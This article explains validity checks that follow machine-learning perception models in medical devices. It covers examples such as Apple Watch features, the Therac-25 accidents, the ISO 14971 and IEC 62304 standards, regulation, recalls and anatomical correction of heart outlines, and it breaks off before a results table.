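# Validity checks placed after machine-learning perception in medical devices

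## What a validity check after a learned model is

Many medical devices contain a perception model, a component that learned its task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. It turns sensor data (a scan, a photograph, a pulse signal) into a statement about the patient, such as an outline of the heart, the label "malignant" or a paragraph of a radiology report. A validity check is a separate stage after the perception model that tests whether a particular output is fit to use. When an output fails, the device can withhold it, hand the case to a clinician, repair the output or substitute a safer value. Device-safety standards rank added safeguards like this below designs that eliminate the hazard, but such designs are often not feasible with learned models.

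Such checks are older than current machine learning. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys them for autonomous systems, and one of the names it lists, "safety kernel", dates from the 1980s. A classic monitor applies a rule to something easy to measure. For example, a factory robot can compare its braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle, and stop in time. Learned perception has no such simple measurement to check against. If a simple instrument could tell whether a pale patch on a head scan is a bleed, nobody would need the model. The check therefore has to judge the model's answer without knowing the right one, which causes most of the difficulty.

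### The chain in a wristwatch

The Apple Watch has a feature that looks for signs of chronic high blood pressure (Apple, 2025). A light sensor against the wrist records how the volume of blood under the skin changes with each heartbeat, in 60-second segments about every two hours. Before any model processes a segment, the watch checks its accelerometer data and keeps the segment only if the wearer was sitting still. A deep-learning network reduces the segment to a set of features, and a group of linear models turns the features into a risk score. A later stage discards scores from segments recorded during sleep, because Apple trained the model on data from waking hours. It then averages the remaining scores over 30 days and compares the average with a threshold to decide whether to notify the wearer.

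Only part of this is a validity check. The sleep filter qualifies because it discards scores that the model has already produced. The regulator's summary of the feature, which Innolitics reproduces on its website, includes another check, a rule that the wearer gets no notification when there is too little data. This is withholding, meaning that the feature gives no result because the check failed. The sitting-still filter does not qualify because it comes before the model, and neither do the average and the threshold, which are how the feature produces its result.

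A wearer who gets no notification cannot tell from that alone whether the scores were low or the check withheld a result because there were too few of them. The check also does not correct low scores that are wrong. In Apple's validation study, 241 of 585 participants with high blood pressure (41.2%) got a notification, and 1,179 of 1,278 participants without high blood pressure (92.3%) correctly got none. Everyone in that analysis had supplied enough data, so the 344 missed cases came from the scores and the threshold.

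The same watch's electrocardiogram app makes its failures more visible to the user. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review of the app, *De Novo Summary (DEN180044)*, describes two kinds of "inconclusive" result, one for heart rates and rhythms outside the app's two named classes and one for a signal too poor to read. According to Apple's instructions, the app cannot check recordings with a heart rate under 50 or over 150 beats per minute. A user who sees "poor recording" can tighten the strap and try again.

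*RAISE* (Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023), a proposal for safeguards over the whole life of a radiology product, describes three other safeguards closely related to the validity check.

An input-quality gate checks a scan before the model processes it. It confirms that the file is the right kind of scan, that its labels name the right body part, that resolution and use of contrast agent are within set limits, and that noise or movement has not spoiled the image. The result depends only on the scan, so the model can still be wrong about a scan that passes.

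Fleet-wide monitoring works after release and on many patients together. If a hospital changes its scanners and the model's accuracy sinks over the following months, only the accumulated record will show it. By then the individual patients have had their results. (Cardoso and colleagues count one form of this, tracking how the outputs drift over time, among their "output guardrails". Here the term validity check covers only a verdict on the single output, before use.)

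The third neighbour is the clinician who reads the output. The clinician's review is not a sufficient validity check, because a reader who has already seen the model's answer is not judging independently of it. *Uncertainty quantification of U‐Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction*, a study of software that outlines structures on scans, cites work by Dratsch and colleagues in which AI support lowered the diagnostic accuracy even of experienced radiologists. A validity check can keep a bad output off the clinician's screen or mark the doubtful part of it.

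### What a check consults, and what follows a failure

The simplest checks apply plausibility rules, which are fixed conditions that every correct output must meet. For example, a heart chamber must have no holes, and its volume must lie within the human range. In video, an object should not flicker in and out from frame to frame. These rules take little computation and are easy to explain to a regulator. However, they miss wrong outputs that are still plausible, and an expert in the field has to write new rules for each task.

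Other checks use the model's own confidence score, a number meant to rank outputs by how likely they are to be correct. This score usually comes from the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which rescales the raw outputs so that they add up to one. Ferreira and colleagues point out that softmax is only a normalisation and often gives high values to wrong answers, even though its outputs look like probabilities. One popular remedy, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same input through the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. This multiplies the computing time and requires access to the inside of the model, which a hospital that has bought a finished product may not have. The outlining study just mentioned cites its reliance on softmax values as the reason its method does not transfer directly to commercial systems.

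A check can also use a second model. It can compare the outputs of several networks trained for the same task and treat disagreement as a warning. It can also use an autoencoder, a different kind of network that learns to compress and rebuild the training images, and flag any new image that the autoencoder rebuilds badly as unusual. With either approach, the models could fail together for the same reason.

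Another sensor, when one is available, gives the most independent evidence. Engineers have compared a camera model's output with laser range measurements and with images from a second camera. Ferreira and colleagues limit the benefit mostly to tasks that involve geometry, such as locating an object. For a pure classification, such as whether a mole is malignant, a simple extra sensor helps little. In their survey, they are cautious about the merits of all these families of methods. The published experiments conflict, and a benchmark by some of the same researchers found that several methods performed worse than the original papers had reported.

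When an output fails the check, the easiest response to build is to withhold it. Deferring, which means handing the case to a clinician instead of using the model's output, requires an organisation that can handle deferred cases. Cardoso and colleagues want the system to assign each deferred case to a suitable radiologist, give the reason and log it in the patient's record, because a bare "no result" can delay care or leave a patient without follow-up.

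Correcting the output is more ambitious. The clearest example comes from cars. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) start with a detector that draws boxes around pedestrians, sometimes too small. Instead of retraining it, they measure how much each box in the training images would have to grow to cover the whole pedestrian, and take the largest factors (1.9 for width and 1.2 for height in their illustration). A post-processor then enlarges every box by those factors. It does not judge individual outputs, so it is a borderline case of a check. Their formal proof that the enlarged boxes always cover the pedestrian failed until they added an unstated assumption, that the human-drawn labels in the training data really surround the pedestrians. The proof also assumes that the training data represent the road faithfully. The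 method cannot help when the detector misses a pedestrian altogether, because there is no box to enlarge.

The last option is to substitute a safe value or a simpler procedure. In control engineering, this can mean switching from a learned controller to a simpler one. Perception seldom has a simpler substitute, so designers have the system hand over to a human or stop. An emergency stop on a motorway is not obviously safe, and neither is stopping a device that acts on the body, because doing nothing also has effects.

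### Intended use, training data, this output

Designers can build a check to test whether the input is within the intended use, whether it resembles the training data, or whether a particular output is wrong. People often conflate these three questions, which seems to cause much of the confusion in this field.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes three cases using traffic signs. A Chinese sign in front of a car developed for Europe lies outside the intended use. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the training images may contain too few examples for the model to learn it. The model may also fail to learn a third sign because of how its developers tuned the training. For a program that reads adult chest X-rays, the corresponding cases would be a child's X-ray, an adult's X-ray with an unusual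 implant, and an ordinary X-ray on which the program misses a collapsed lung.

The middle case is an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the model's training data. Detecting such inputs has become a large research field. These inputs overlap less than one might expect with the ones the model gets wrong.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to draw a box around the runway in synthetic pictures of a landing. They tested it on 2,212 pictures of 79 other runways, and by a fairly strict standard it was wrong on 20.2% of them. They then added three monitors. The first compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the landing approach the system was designed for. The second measures four properties of the picture, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and rejects values at the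 extremes of the training data. The third examines values inside the network, just before its output, and rejects patterns unlike those of correct detections in training.

In the thickest artificial fog, the network was wrong on 29.3% of pictures and right on 70.7%. The training-data monitor rejected nearly all the pictures because they looked unfamiliar. These included about 94% of the pictures the network got right, or 66.6% of the whole set. The opposite error occurred on the ordinary test set, where 12.7% of all pictures passed both input monitors but the network got them wrong.

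The third question is not the only one that matters. Under the heaviest random noise, the network failed on 81.6% of pictures, and the training-data monitor rejected all of them. The monitor inside the network caught failures on only 4.7% of all pictures, presumably because the noise had distorted the numbers it relies on. All three monitors were deliberately simple, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. A check on familiarity rejects many good answers, and a check tied to the model can fail when the model does.

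### Measuring a check

Four measures describe how well a check separates right from wrong outputs. The catch rate is the share of the model's wrong outputs that the check rejects. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Coverage is the share of cases in which the output passes. Residual error is the error rate among the outputs that pass, which is the error rate the device's user experiences.

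In an invented example, a model reads 10,000 scans and gets 500 wrong. The validity check catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the correct outputs.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output passes | 8,550 | 100 | 8,650 |
| Output fails | 950 | 400 | 1,350 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

Coverage is 86.5%, and residual error is 100 out of 8,650, or about 1.2%, down from 5%. But the other 1,350 cases must be handled another way, and the model was right in 950 of them (70%). If a radiologist spends five minutes on each of the 1,350 cases, reading them takes about 112 hours.

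In general, with a model error rate e, a catch rate c and a false-alarm rate f,

coverage = 1 − ec − (1 − e)f

residual error = e(1 − c) / coverage

If the model makes fewer errors and the check stays the same, a larger share of the check's alarms will be false. Suppose the developers improve the model until only 100 of the 10,000 outputs are wrong. The check now catches 80 errors and raises 990 false alarms, so more than nine in ten of the outputs it flags are correct. A clinician who receives these alarms will soon stop taking them seriously. Radiologists know the same effect from rare diseases, and *ESR Essentials*, practice advice from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, warns that accuracy, sensitivity and specificity often misrepresent real performance when the condition is uncommon.

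A catch rate of 80% at 10% false alarms is also generous. The following figures are calculated from the runway study's results, which are given as shares of all pictures. With all three monitors switched on, the system caught 48% of the network's errors and rejected 39% of its correct answers. Coverage fell to 59%, and residual error was 17.7%, against 20.2% with no monitor. The two input monitors on their own rejected a third of the pictures and reduced residual error only to 19.5%, hardly better than rejecting the same share at random, which would have left it at 20.2%. Dario and colleagues report that the three monitors together remove about half of the dangerous pictures, but that the loss of availability is too high for safety-critical use. A buyer can learn very little from a catch rate without also knowing the coverage and residual error.

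Many checks give each output a suspicion score rather than a pass or fail, so someone has to choose the threshold above which an output fails. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises the score's performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC is useful for comparing methods, but a device has to run at one threshold, and two checks with the same AUROC can differ a lot at the threshold a hospital would want. Some researchers therefore also report the share of wrong outputs caught at the threshold where 95% of correct outputs pass.

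For outlines there is a prior problem, which is deciding what counts as wrong. The usual measure of agreement between two outlines is the Dice overlap,

Dice = 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|)

where A is the set of picture elements inside the model's outline, B the set inside an expert's, and A∩B the set inside both. If the model marks 100 pixels, the expert marks 80 and they share 72, Dice is 144/180, or 0.8. Identical outlines score 1, and outlines that do not touch score 0. An "error" is then any outline below some chosen value, and moving that value changes every rate in the table above. Dice also needs the expert's outline, which does not exist for a new patient. A check on a working device can only estimate it.

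Overlap also doesn't measure safety. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a closely related measure used in pedestrian detection. A box much larger than the pedestrian scores badly but keeps the car at a distance, while a tighter box that cuts off an arm may score well. Whether a slightly oversized outline does harm depends on how the clinician intends to use it.

### How often products contain one

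Published accounts suggest that validity checks after a learned model are uncommon in medical devices. Some manufacturers add confidence estimates or separate quality control to their radiology products, but Cardoso and colleagues wrote in 2023 that such output guardrails were "only seldom in place". They attributed the general lack of built-in safety mechanisms to cost and complexity. With nearly 700 AI devices on the market at the time, they thought it unrealistic for every manufacturer to build its own, and proposed that hospitals run the checks on the shared platform they use to operate all their AI products.

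The remark deserves some caution because fourteen people who know the field well made it in passing, without a count to support it, in a paper that argues for a particular remedy. The market has also doubled since then. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports an analysis of 1,430 devices the FDA had authorised by December 2025, 76% of them in radiology, but it covers medical specialties, not safeguards.

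Other writing on clinical AI supports the same conclusion, also without giving a count. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review, finds that most current systems give a class label or a probability but no information on how far to trust it. In the interviews for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one radiologist complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". That is one person's experience, and the consumer electrocardiogram app that can return an "inconclusive" result is a counterexample. A proper count would probably have to come from manufacturers, since many of the FDA's public summaries omit even the design of the study behind a device.

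## How device-safety standards rank a check against a safer design

Engineers who argue for separate safeguards in medical devices often cite the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that contained no learned model. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) began selling it in late 1982. It treated shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays made from the same beam. Hospitals had only eleven of the machines, but six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and regulators' files.

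### The Therac-25 and its predecessors

AECL and a French company, CGR, had built two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, by adding a computer to accelerators that could already run without one. Both kept the usual hardware interlocks, which are circuits or mechanical parts that stop a machine from operating in a dangerous state. For the Therac-25, AECL left out some of these interlocks and used software for much of what they had done. Some hardware protection remained, including a system that cut the power after a hardware fault, so the common claim that software alone protected the patient is slightly overstated.

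In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, then went back and changed it to "e" for electrons. The program stored the mode and energy in a two-byte variable. One routine used one byte to position the turntable, which puts the right equipment in the beam's path, and another used the other byte to set up the beam. Setting the magnets took about eight seconds, and an edit completed in that time could change the turntable position but not the beam settings. The turntable and the beam were then set for different treatments, and apparently no part of the software compared the two. The prescription was for 180 rads (an older unit of absorbed radiation), but according to Leveson and Turner, later simulations gave possible doses of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The patient died five months later. In April the same error caused an overdose in a second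 Tyler patient, who died within three weeks.

The Therac-25 stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and presented the stop as a low-priority pause. The display showed 6 units delivered out of 202 because the intense beam had saturated the radiation detectors, causing a low reading. After months of harmless stops, the operator pressed the key to proceed, and the patient felt a second shock. The machine had a safeguard, but it depended on detectors that failed under an intense beam and on an operator who had learned to override it.

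The Therac-20 contained the same programming error. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students started using the machine. The students' odd ways of editing the screen triggered the bug, but independent circuits monitoring the beam kept it from turning on. The two machines differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled experiment, but it is unusually good evidence for an independent barrier because the same bug killed patients on the machine that lacked one.

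An accident in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 is more instructive about software checks, because AECL's program did check the turntable's position. As Leveson and Turner describe it, one routine added 1 to a counter on every pass, and the program ran the position check only if the counter was not zero. The counter was one byte long, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass, and this flaw made the program skip its own check. The operator happened to press "set" at such a moment, and the beam came on at full energy with the turntable in the wrong place.

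The FDA concluded that software alone could not assure safe operation, and in February 1987 it demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse of dangerous strength. The company's 1983 safety analysis had left out software errors and, without justification, put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion. After an accident in 1985, AECL changed some switches and claimed to have improved safety by at least five orders of magnitude. Leveson and Turner cite this in warning against risk figures that omit whatever is hard to quantify. The warning applies equally to a manufacturer who multiplies a model's error rate by its check's miss rate as if the two were independent.

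How much of this carries over to learned models? The lesson about independence does, I would say more fully than the lesson about hardware.

A check on learned perception is harder to build than a check on the position of the Therac-25's turntable, because a cheap sensor can measure that position and perception offers nothing so easy to measure. A check on perception may also reject many correct outputs every day, whereas a blown fuse causes a delay of a few minutes. A second barrier is still more desirable for learned perception, because a model's mistakes are spread through its ordinary work and can't be removed by correcting a faulty line of code. A programmer could find and remove the Therac-25 bug behind the Tyler accidents, even if, as Leveson and Turner insist, there will always be another one.

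Adding a barrier in software can introduce new errors. In *The Therac-25*, written thirty years after the accidents, Leveson (2017) argued for protection in both the software and the system around it. She also observed that many, perhaps most, of the errors in working software are in the routines that handle errors. A validity check is such a routine, so it needs as much testing as the model.

### The order of risk controls in ISO 14971

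ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to consider inherently safe design first, then protective measures, then safety information and, where appropriate, training. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* describes the first option as eliminating the risk so that the hazardous situation cannot occur, and gives the example of a single-use device that cannot be reused. A protective measure leaves the hazard in the design but adds something that keeps it from reaching the patient, as the Therac-20's circuits did. Safety information leaves protection to the user. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device manufacturers, gives the example of a pop-up warning that two prescribed medicines reinforce each other. Manufacturers may still use information after considering the other options.

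A better model qualifies as the top option under BSI's description only if the dangerous error can no longer happen, even though it changes the design and adds no safeguard. A model that misses 2% of bleeds instead of 5% still produces the same hazardous situation, but less often. A manufacturer could fairly argue that lowering the probability of harm through design is still risk control by design, but that does not make an imperfect model inherently safe.

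For a perception model, inherently safe design more plausibly means limiting what a wrong output can do. Suppose a program can only move urgent scans forward in a radiologist's queue and can never remove one. If it misses a bleed, the scan keeps roughly its normal place and the radiologist still reads it. The model is no more accurate than before, but the design has ruled out one hazard, a scan that nobody reads. (Other hazards remain, such as a delay to the scans that others overtake.)

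A validity check is a protective measure if the device responds to a failed check by withholding the output or deferring the case. If the device instead shows the output with a "low confidence" label, the check is closer to safety information, because it works only if the reader notices the label and responds. The boundary is not sharp, since manufacturers commonly class alarms as protective measures, and alarms also depend on someone responding. In one accident with the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, the operator saw the message "Malfunction 54" and resumed treatment, which gave the patient a second overdose.

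The standard requires manufacturers to search for designs that remove the hazard. If the model still makes errors after that search is exhausted, improving the model and adding a check can each reduce the risk, but neither can eliminate it. The manufacturer then has to compare the two by their effects and need not always improve the model first.

In the earlier invented example, the model makes 500 errors in 10,000 scans. Retraining that halves the errors leaves 250, and every scan still gets a result. A check that catches half the errors and wrongly fails 10% of the correct outputs also leaves 250, but it sends 1,200 scans elsewhere, including 950 that the model had read correctly. Retraining is clearly preferable on those numbers. If retraining can only reduce the errors to 450, the check prevents far more errors but creates far more work, and the order of controls does not specify how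 many extra readings are worth doing to avoid one error. Retraining also changes a device that regulators have already reviewed, although manufacturers can get some updates authorized in advance.

A manufacturer can use both a safer design and a check. ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to examine whether a risk control creates new risks. For a check, the obvious new risk is that withholding a result delays a diagnosis.

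In June 2026, ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, a technical specification on applying ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning (ISO, 2026). It excludes devices built on large language models. The FDA discusses generative devices in a separate 2026 paper.

### When an external check lowers the software's class

A second standard, IEC 62304, covers how manufacturers develop and maintain medical software. The manufacturer assigns each software system to class A, B or C. Class A means that a failure cannot lead to an unacceptable risk, class B that it could cause a non-serious injury, and class C that it could cause serious injury or death. Higher classes require more documented design and testing, so an external safeguard can reduce the manufacturer's work by lowering the class.

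To determine the software's class, the manufacturer assumes a probability of 1 that the software will fail. This assumption is used only for classification, which the Johner Institute says manufacturers tend to overlook. The manufacturer then considers risk controls outside the software system. If these controls make the remaining risk acceptable, the software can drop to class A. If they limit the possible harm to a non-serious injury, it can drop from class C to class B.

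The 2006 edition accepted only hardware controls for this purpose, like those on the Therac-20. IEC's *Amendment 1*, from 2015, revised the classification to also accept an independent software system or a clinical procedure as an external control. For a model that outlines tumours for radiotherapy, the control could therefore be a separate program that blocks implausible outlines or a mandatory review by a physicist. In either case, the manufacturer needs evidence that the control makes the risk acceptable.

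Under IEC 62304, a check inside a software system does not lower that system's safety class, because only risk controls outside the system can do that. The manufacturer has to assume that the check fails along with the rest of the system, as happened in the Therac-25 accident at Yakima. The check still counts as a risk control under ISO 14971. IEC 62304 allows parts of one system to have different classes if the manufacturer can show that they are effectively separated, for instance by running them on different processors.

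Software that carries out a risk control is classified according to the risk it controls, so a check against serious injury needs rigorous development even when it is a separate program. Separating the check can still be worthwhile, because a short program that tests whether an outline has holes is much easier to examine than a network with millions of learned values.

In the standard, independence concerns how the software is built, so a learned check can satisfy it while offering little protection. Two networks in separate programs on separate computers may still miss the same faint bleeds because they learned from the same scans. To find out how much protection the check adds, a manufacturer would have to measure how often the model and the check are wrong on the same cases.

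The current edition of IEC 62304 is still the 2006 text as amended in 2015. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes a draft that replaces the three classes with two levels of rigour. The lower level corresponds roughly to class A, and the upper level to classes B and C together. If this change is adopted, an external check that now brings software from class C down to B would no longer change its level, because the check would have to bring the software down to the lower level. The change may not survive, since the first committee draft received nearly 1,500 comments. In July 2026 the Johner Institute expected a second committee draft within weeks and thought publication might slip to 2029. An earlier attempt at a second edition was withdrawn around the start of 2022.

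### What regulators ask for

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 7, 2025) sets out what manufacturers should submit when they seek authorization for a device that uses AI, including material on risk assessment, labelling, validation and monitoring after release. The FDA builds on ISO 14971 for risk assessment and pays particular attention to users who lack or misunderstand the information they need to interpret an output. It also asks manufacturers to describe any processing applied to the model's output, which would include a validity check.

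The FDA's draft guidance addresses uncertainty more for the device as a whole than for individual cases. A confidence interval around a device's sensitivity shows how precisely the manufacturer measured it, but not whether the model is likely to be wrong about a particular scan. The FDA states that "should" in its guidance means recommended, not required, and that manufacturers may take another approach that satisfies the law. Even a final version would therefore not in itself require devices to withhold doubtful outputs.

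The FDA had not yet finalised the draft when it drew up *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, its device centre's work plan for the year to September 2026. The plan lists the final version on its B-list of lower-priority documents.

European law comes closer to naming a check but does not require one. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them accurate, robust and secure. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and providers may achieve this through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". A device that withholds an output and hands the case to a clinician would be a natural example of a fail-safe plan, but a provider could also try to meet the duty in other ways. Article 9 orders risk measures much as ISO 14971 does, with design first, then measures against the risks that design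 cannot eliminate, then information and training.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act treats a device as high-risk if it meets two conditions: AI is the device itself or one of its safety components, and an outside body has to assess the device before sale. The duties for these devices were due to start in August 2027. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which the National Law Review reported as entering into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them to August 2, 2028.

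### Recalls and reported injuries

Evidence on how AI devices fail after release is still limited. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) compared 950 FDA-cleared AI devices with the agency's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recall events. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the events to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delayed or lost function.

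Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for all devices that reach the US market through the same main route, 510(k), which does not require prospective testing on people. The 43.4% is a share of recall events, not devices. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so one device could contribute many, and 96.6% of the devices had no recall in their first year. Devices cleared after 2022 were also followed too briefly for late recalls to appear, which probably inflates the early share.

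Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for manufacturer type, clearance period and medical specialty. This supports better testing before release, but it is not direct evidence about validity checks because the study did not record which devices had one. "Diagnostic or measurement error" is also a broad category that could include faulty sensors as well as faulty models. The study used public summaries of validation and left out software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls.

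The most serious recent allegations concern the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its seller, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. Reuters reports that the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events since. According to those reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of the cases allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. Two patients who had strokes are suing in Texas. According to Tangermann's *AI-Powered Surgery Tool Repeatedly Injuring Patients, Lawsuits Claim*, one suit also alleges that Acclarent accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology.

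These claims are unproven, and Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system or its AI and any injury. Reuters could not independently verify the claims, and FDA reports of this kind may be incomplete and are not meant to establish causes. The before-and-after counts also omit the number of operations in each period, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate.

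It is unclear whether the learned component produced the alleged errors. Acclarent has said that the component identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a path between two points that the surgeon chooses. If the fault lay in tracking the instruments, a validity check on the model's output might not have detected it. A check might have helped if the model had mislabelled the anatomy, but the lawsuits and FDA reports, as Reuters describes them, do not show whether TruDi had one or what it would have caught.

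## Checking and correcting heart outlines with anatomical rules

Software that outlines the heart shows a validity check at work more clearly than the TruDi reports do, because researchers have published the rules, the faulty outlines and the results. A perception model labels every pixel of an MRI or ultrasound image as left ventricle (the main pumping chamber), myocardium (the muscle wall around it), another chamber or background. From these labels the software estimates the volume of the left ventricle when it is full and again when it has contracted. The two volumes give the ejection fraction, the share of the blood that leaves the ventricle with each beat:

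ejection fraction = (full volume − contracted volume) / full volume

A ventricle that shrinks from 120 to 50 millilitres has an ejection fraction of 58%.

By 2019 the best networks agreed with an expert about as closely, on average, as a second expert would, but some of their outlines were anatomically impossible. *Deep Learning Segmentation in 2D echocardiography using the CAMUS dataset* (Leclerc, Smistad and colleagues, 2019) compared two versions of the U-Net, the standard network design for outlining medical images, on ultrasound images from 500 patients. The larger version had the better Dice overlap with the expert's outlines, yet 16% of its outlines had impossible shapes, against 5% for the smaller one. A small hole or stray patch can make a shape impossible but barely lowers the Dice score, because it involves few pixels.

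### The rules and how software computes them

Painchaud, Skandarani and colleagues built a second stage that finds anatomically impossible outlines and replaces them. They introduced it for MRI in *Cardiac MRI Segmentation with Strong Anatomical Guarantees* (2019) and extended it to ultrasound in *Cardiac Segmentation with Strong Anatomical Guarantees* (2020). The MRI version has 16 criteria for short-axis views, which are slices across the left ventricle. These show the ventricle as a disc inside a ring of muscle, with the right ventricle beside it. The ultrasound version has 12 criteria for long-axis views, which show the heart lengthwise.

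All 28 are plausibility rules, and ordinary image processing can check them from the labels alone. To find a hole in the left ventricle, a standard method starts at the edge of the image and spreads through every neighbouring pixel that does not have the left-ventricle label. Any such pixel that the spread never reaches lies in a hole. To find duplicates, the software counts the groups of touching pixels that share a label, because a heart has only one left ventricle. Another rule is that the left ventricle must not touch the background or the right ventricle in a short-axis slice. The software can test this by checking the neighbours of each left-ventricle pixel.

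Other criteria measure shape. One compares the area A of the ventricle with the area of a circle that has the same perimeter P:

circularity = 4πA / P²

Circularity is 1 for a circle, 0.79 for a square, and lower for a ragged outline. For ultrasound, one rule uses the ratio of the muscle wall's minimum thickness to its maximum. Another uses the ratio of the ventricle's width to the wall's average thickness, to catch a wall that is too thin for its chamber.

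Painchaud and colleagues used the training data, which include both healthy and diseased hearts, to set the thresholds for their shape rules so that no clinically relevant outline would fail them.

As listed, none of the 28 criteria requires a chamber to be present, so a set of labels with no left ventricle would pass the checks for a hole in the ventricle and for a second copy of it. A later list of ten ultrasound rules, in the supplement to *Domain Adaptation of Echocardiography Segmentation Via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), fixes this by first requiring some left ventricle pixels and some muscle pixels.

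### How a variational autoencoder represents a heart

The rules can reject an outline, but they can't supply a better one. To produce better outlines, Painchaud and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on expert outlines. Its first half, the encoder, turns a 256 by 256 grid of labels into a list of 32 numbers called the latent vector. Its second half, the decoder, turns that list back into a grid. The 32 numbers work like coordinates in a 32-dimensional "latent space", where each point decodes to a shape.

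With an ordinary autoencoder, a point halfway between the encodings of two valid heart outlines may decode to an implausible shape, because training did not cover the space between them. A variational autoencoder encodes each outline as the centre and spread of a small cloud instead of a single point. During training, the decoder rebuilds the outline from a random point in that cloud, so neighbouring points decode to similar shapes. A penalty also pulls all the clouds towards one standard bell-shaped distribution around zero, which helps keep them from drifting apart and leaving gaps.

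Painchaud and colleagues added a third requirement. A single artificial neuron has to predict, from the latent vector, how far along the heart the slice lies, from 0 at the base to 1 at the tip. (For ultrasound it predicts the moment in the contraction.) One neuron can fit only a straight-line relationship, so the encoder has to arrange the shapes in an orderly way. Training minimises the sum of the three parts:

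loss = rebuilding error + distance of the cloud from the standard distribution + (predicted position − true position)²

To test the arrangement, they took random pairs of expert outlines, moved from one to the other in 25 steps and counted how many of the decoded shapes broke a rule. On MRI, 65% of shapes did so with an ordinary autoencoder and 5.8% with a plain variational one. Adding the extra neuron to the variational autoencoder raised the rate to 8.5%, but it fell to 1.25% when every heart was also first turned and centred in the same way.

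The space was still almost empty. The MRI data supplied 1,902 expert outlines, while merely cutting each of the 32 axes at zero creates more than four billion compartments. The remedy was to draw random points z from a bell-shaped distribution Q fitted to the expert points, decode each one and run the rules on the result. With u a random number between 0 and 1, the program kept a point if

u < valid(z) × P(z) / (M × Q(z))

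Here valid(z) is 1 if the decoded shape passes every criterion and 0 otherwise, P is the estimated density of the expert points, and M is a scaling constant. The program therefore rejected every invalid shape and accepted valid ones more often in regions where real hearts are common. It continued until it had four million valid points for each type of image.

### One faulty outline, step by step

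Suppose that a network outlines an MRI slice through the middle of the heart. It leaves a gap in the ring of muscle, so the left ventricle touches the background, and it also labels a stray patch elsewhere in the chest as right ventricle. (The case is invented, but both faults are typical.)

The outline fails two of the 16 criteria, one for the contact and one for the second right ventricle. If it had passed them all, the software would have left it unchanged. Instead, the software uses the network's own outline to locate the heart, then centres the labels and rotates them into the standard position. The encoder then encodes them as a latent vector z.

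Decoding z straight away would often be enough, since the decoder has learned only from valid shapes. It is not reliable, though. For the network that won the 2017 challenge behind the MRI dataset, this shortcut reduced 128 impossible slices to 21. The full method therefore looks up the nearest of the four million valid points, n, and moves z towards it along a straight line:

new point = z + α(n − z), with α between 0 and 1

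At α = 1 the shape is certainly valid, but it may have changed more than necessary, so the software looks for a smaller move by repeated halving. Suppose the decoded shape passes at 0.5, fails at 0.25, passes at 0.375, and fails at 0.3125 and 0.34375. After these five tries, the software stops and uses 0.375, the smallest move that passed. The decoder draws that shape, and the software turns it back to the original position and replaces the old outline with the new one, which has a closed ring and one right ventricle. The process takes about a second per image.

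The second stage never uses the MRI scan. It closes the gap in the ring because expert outlines have closed rings, regardless of what the scan shows there.

### Results on MRI and ultrasound

The MRI test set covers 50 patients and nearly 1,080 slices. Painchaud and colleagues corrected the outlines from eleven methods, ten of which were entries to the challenge. The table lists five of the eleven methods and their errors in left-ventricular ejection fraction, in percentage points.

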